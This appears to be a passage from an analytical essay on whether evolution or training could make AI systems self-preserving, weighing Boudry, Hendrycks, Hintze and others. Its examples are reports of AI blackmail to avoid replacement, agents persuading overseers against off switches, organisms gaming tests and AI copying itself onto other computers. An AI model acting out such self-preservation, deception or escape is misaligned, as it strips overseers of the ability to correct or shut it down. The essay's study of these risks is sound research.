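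Boudry's argument is stronger when applied to existing language models. In one test, Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. It learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Boudry interprets the threat as the continuation of a story full of strong hints. This interpretation is plausible for the same reasons that language models' behaviour in artificial-life worlds is hard to interpret. He also grants that a model acting out a deception can do as much harm as one that intends to deceive.

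If he is right about the role-play, though, Zador and LeCun overlooked a route to self-preserving behaviour. People evolved, they wrote about trying to stay alive, and the model learned from what they wrote.

### Does competition already amount to natural selection?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) agrees that natural selection tends to make creatures selfish but thinks it will shape AI too. He bases this on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which don't mention genes or living things.

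- Variation: individuals differ. AI systems differ in their goals, their planning ability and their models of the world.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems, imitate rivals, and reuse designs and data even when they train a new system from scratch.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt some systems widely and drop the rest.

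Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to select among AI systems. In his scenario, one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they do better and other companies copy them. Agents that persuade their overseers that an off switch is a needless risk, or that make themselves essential to a power grid, are harder to remove and so last longer.

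He explains that many of these agents would protect themselves because they can't achieve their goals unless they keep functioning. This is Omohundro's argument, but here it is part of an argument about evolution, in which companies would select agents for their results and self-preservation would spread because it helps agents produce those results.

The three conditions establish that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. Hendrycks supports them with the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. When copies are exact, it reduces to

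change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose 10% of systems resist being switched off, and every other system leaves one copy. If the resisters leave an average of 1.2 copies each, their share rises to 11.8% in one generation. If customers dislike resisters, so that they leave only 0.5 copies each, their share falls to 5.3%. All three conditions hold in both cases.

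Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. He counts a system's behavior as selfish if the system spreads at others' expense, whether or not it intends to, and says that this often applies when an AI takes over a person's job. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the examples include AI systems that help people build smarter but less understandable successors. Such traits could well spread through the market without any system trying to survive.

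### Breeding compared with natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are docile as a result. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and discard.

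They don't claim that domestication guarantees safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They argue that the result depends on what the breeder wants, so selection alone doesn't show that a system will be selfish. They add that competition needn't erode safety, and that it helped make flying safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, where engineers can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant.

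Boudry and Friederich argue that the comparison would fail if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time or money, selection would favour the ones that were hardest to remove. This could happen by accident, or because somebody set up such a contest on purpose. They agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous.

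Boudry and Friederich's definition of domestication is open to dispute. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose through a wider range of interactions than human control. But Boudry and Friederich could drop the word and still ask who controls reproduction.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Steels built the Brussels robots that had to work for their electricity. He and his co-authors are less reassured by the comparison with animals, and Boudry quotes and answers several of their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

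One difference between breeding animals and developing AI is that breeders usually selected for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans control animals largely because humans are cleverer. Boudry replies that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This reply is weak because a better chess program is better only at chess. An AI system that gets better at general planning may also get better at evading its overseers.

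Another objection is that many people can copy and modify openly available models, and some will select for evading filters or attacking computer systems. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that a criminal who breeds harmful software is still a breeder. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but a criminal who wants systems that are hard to shut down could still produce them this way.

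### Getting more than the breeder asked for

The disagreement so far is mostly about who decides what gets copied. In evolutionary robotics, the experimenters decided this completely, but the robots still evolved behaviours that earned no points. Floreano and Mondada's robots evolved to recharge, and the robots with blue lights evolved to hide food from competitors. All of these robots were fully domesticated, since none could reproduce without the experimenters' computer.

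Such results weaken Zador and LeCun's reassurance about AI, though not their account of animals. People set the robots' goal, as Zador and LeCun recommend, but that didn't determine how the robots would pursue it. The results support the reply from instrumental convergence more than one might expect, since recharging spread as a means to the goal even in robots that couldn't plan. But having a goal doesn't always lead to self-preservation, as the Seaquest players that ran out of oxygen show.

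Hendrycks can use the same cases to argue that selecting for performance may produce traits nobody wanted. But unwanted traits aren't always selfish. The Q*bert player sacrificed its lives for points, and the robots with lights helped one another when they were clones.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems won't become selfish by default because people control their reproduction. But breeders select on what they can measure, and any heritable trait that improves the measured result can spread too. Their own example of crop breeders who accidentally produced poisonous potatoes shows how selection can go wrong when breeders don't understand the underlying mechanism.

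They also consider the objection that an AI system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They answer that this is nearly circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to have something to hide. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would require deception to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively.

The Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested are an answer to the charge of circularity. They had no hidden motives, yet over many generations they evolved to copy themselves faster outside the test, and Charles Ofria's first fix didn't stop this.

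Avida's organisms copied themselves, so that case is weaker evidence about breeding than it looks. Ofria controlled only which mutants the system deleted, and the pressure to copy faster came from the organisms' own reproduction. The case is closer to what Müller and colleagues fear, which is that imperfect attempts to contain evolving AI could select for AI that evades them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An AI model that can't copy itself faces no such pressure unless passing a test affects whether people keep it or what it learns.

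The comparison with domestication therefore holds only in part. Control over copying lets people change the score when they notice a problem, and Ofria's last repair worked. But this control doesn't guarantee that self-preservation won't emerge, because self-preservation can improve the score. Boudry and Friederich would need to show that developers' tests don't reward it, or that developers would notice if the tests did.

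### How gradient descent differs

Most of today's AI systems don't come from breeding in the literal sense either. Developers train them by gradient descent, which adjusts one network over and over instead of choosing among many. At each step, a computer works out how a tiny change to each connection would affect the network's error on some examples. It then changes every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

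new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of connection strengths, L is the error, ∇L lists how steeply the error changes with each strength, and η sets the step size.

Gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms can both reduce a network's error, but gradient descent does so without a population, offspring or death. For example, if a network has a single connection of strength θ = 1 and its error is (θ − 3)², the slope of the error is −4, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises θ to 1.4. An evolutionary algorithm would instead make altered copies of the network, say with θ at 0.8 and 1.3, measure their errors and keep the one at 1.3. Neither method requires the network to understand its purpose.

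When a language model learns to predict text, training scores each prediction by how well it matches the actual next word. A prediction can't make the model last longer or give it more chances to score well, so nothing in this process rewards survival, although the model can learn about survival from the text.

Reinforcement learning can be different. If something can stop an agent halfway through its task, actions that keep it running will tend to bring more reward, and gradient descent will make those actions more likely. Recharging had a similar benefit in Lausanne, where it gave a robot more time to score. So whether a system evolved or learned by gradient descent matters less than whether it scores more by running longer and can affect how long it runs.

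Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model's deception is only apparent, because whether the deception succeeds has no effect on the model's future copies. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

Drexler's description fits most training, but Boudry's conclusion doesn't follow from it. The best robot of Floreano and Mondada's last generation had no stake in the future either, since evolution had ended and it would leave no offspring. It still drove to the charger when its battery ran low. A trained model could likewise keep a habit that earned reward during training, even if the habit no longer benefits it.

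Selection by people resumes after training, when developers compare models and decide which to release. Boudry notes that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which he takes as a sign that domestication works. But retraining works only for the behaviour the companies catch. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object that developers can test only outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked without understanding genetics. But a breeder's mistake affects one litter at first, while a company may give copies of the same model to millions of people.

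### AI systems that copy and vary

Recent experiments have come closer to letting AI systems reproduce, but a drive to survive did not evolve in any of those described here. Müller and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and made copies there. They acknowledge that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

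Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, explains why such copying may not lead to evolution. A model that copies the file containing its connection strengths, or weights, makes a perfect copy, so there are no differences for selection to act on. Hintze compares several other ways a model might reproduce.

| How the model reproduces | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies its weights | None | Replicates but can't evolve |
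| Writes a program that trains its offspring | Errors in writing the program | Replicates, and improves under selection |
| Copies and alters its weights | Changes made by code the model writes | Breaks down, stops changing, or adapts a little and stalls |
| Teaches its offspring from its own output | Errors in the output | Passes on the program almost exactly, but only part of its knowledge |

In the second method, a program of 1,791 characters serves as the genome. Running it trains a small language model only to write out the same program. A sandbox then runs the copy the model writes, and the cycle repeats. The sandbox stops a model from copying its parent's file, so everything a model inherits has to come through the program.

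Hintze followed one line of descent in small language models for three generations and took 20 offspring from each model. Between 14 and 15 of each 20 were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because it broke the code. When he added comments that the computer copies but never runs, a harmless mutation appeared in them and passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring. So small language models can inherit variation, and selection improved them in further experiments.

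These models evolved to reproduce, not to protect themselves. A model that only writes out its own program can't avoid a shutdown or gather resources, so neither behaviour could have appeared in the experiment. Selection did favour more accurate copying. Hintze points out that a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero, which would end its evolution. He also finds that reproducing by teaching offspring is still too expensive and technically difficult for a large language model.

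Larger systems still depend on human choices. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system for improving coding agents, a language model writes a new version of an agent and the system tests it on programming problems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. His reading fits the published design better, but agents in such a system could still evolve unwanted ways to pass the tests.

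The agents in OpenLife acted to stay in operation without having evolved. Masumori and his colleagues ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each had a budget, and running out counted as death. The agents saved money and changed strategy when their budgets fell, and they rewrote the files that described their identities. But the designers had organised each agent around its own persistence and removed a default instruction against self-preservation. The behaviour therefore came from the design and from what the language models had already learned.

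In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need measurable ways to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Hintze's results suggest that counting copies wouldn't be enough. An escaped model that copied its weights exactly could spread widely, but its copies would keep whatever tendencies training had given them. Selection could begin only if the copies started to change, or if different models escaped and competed.
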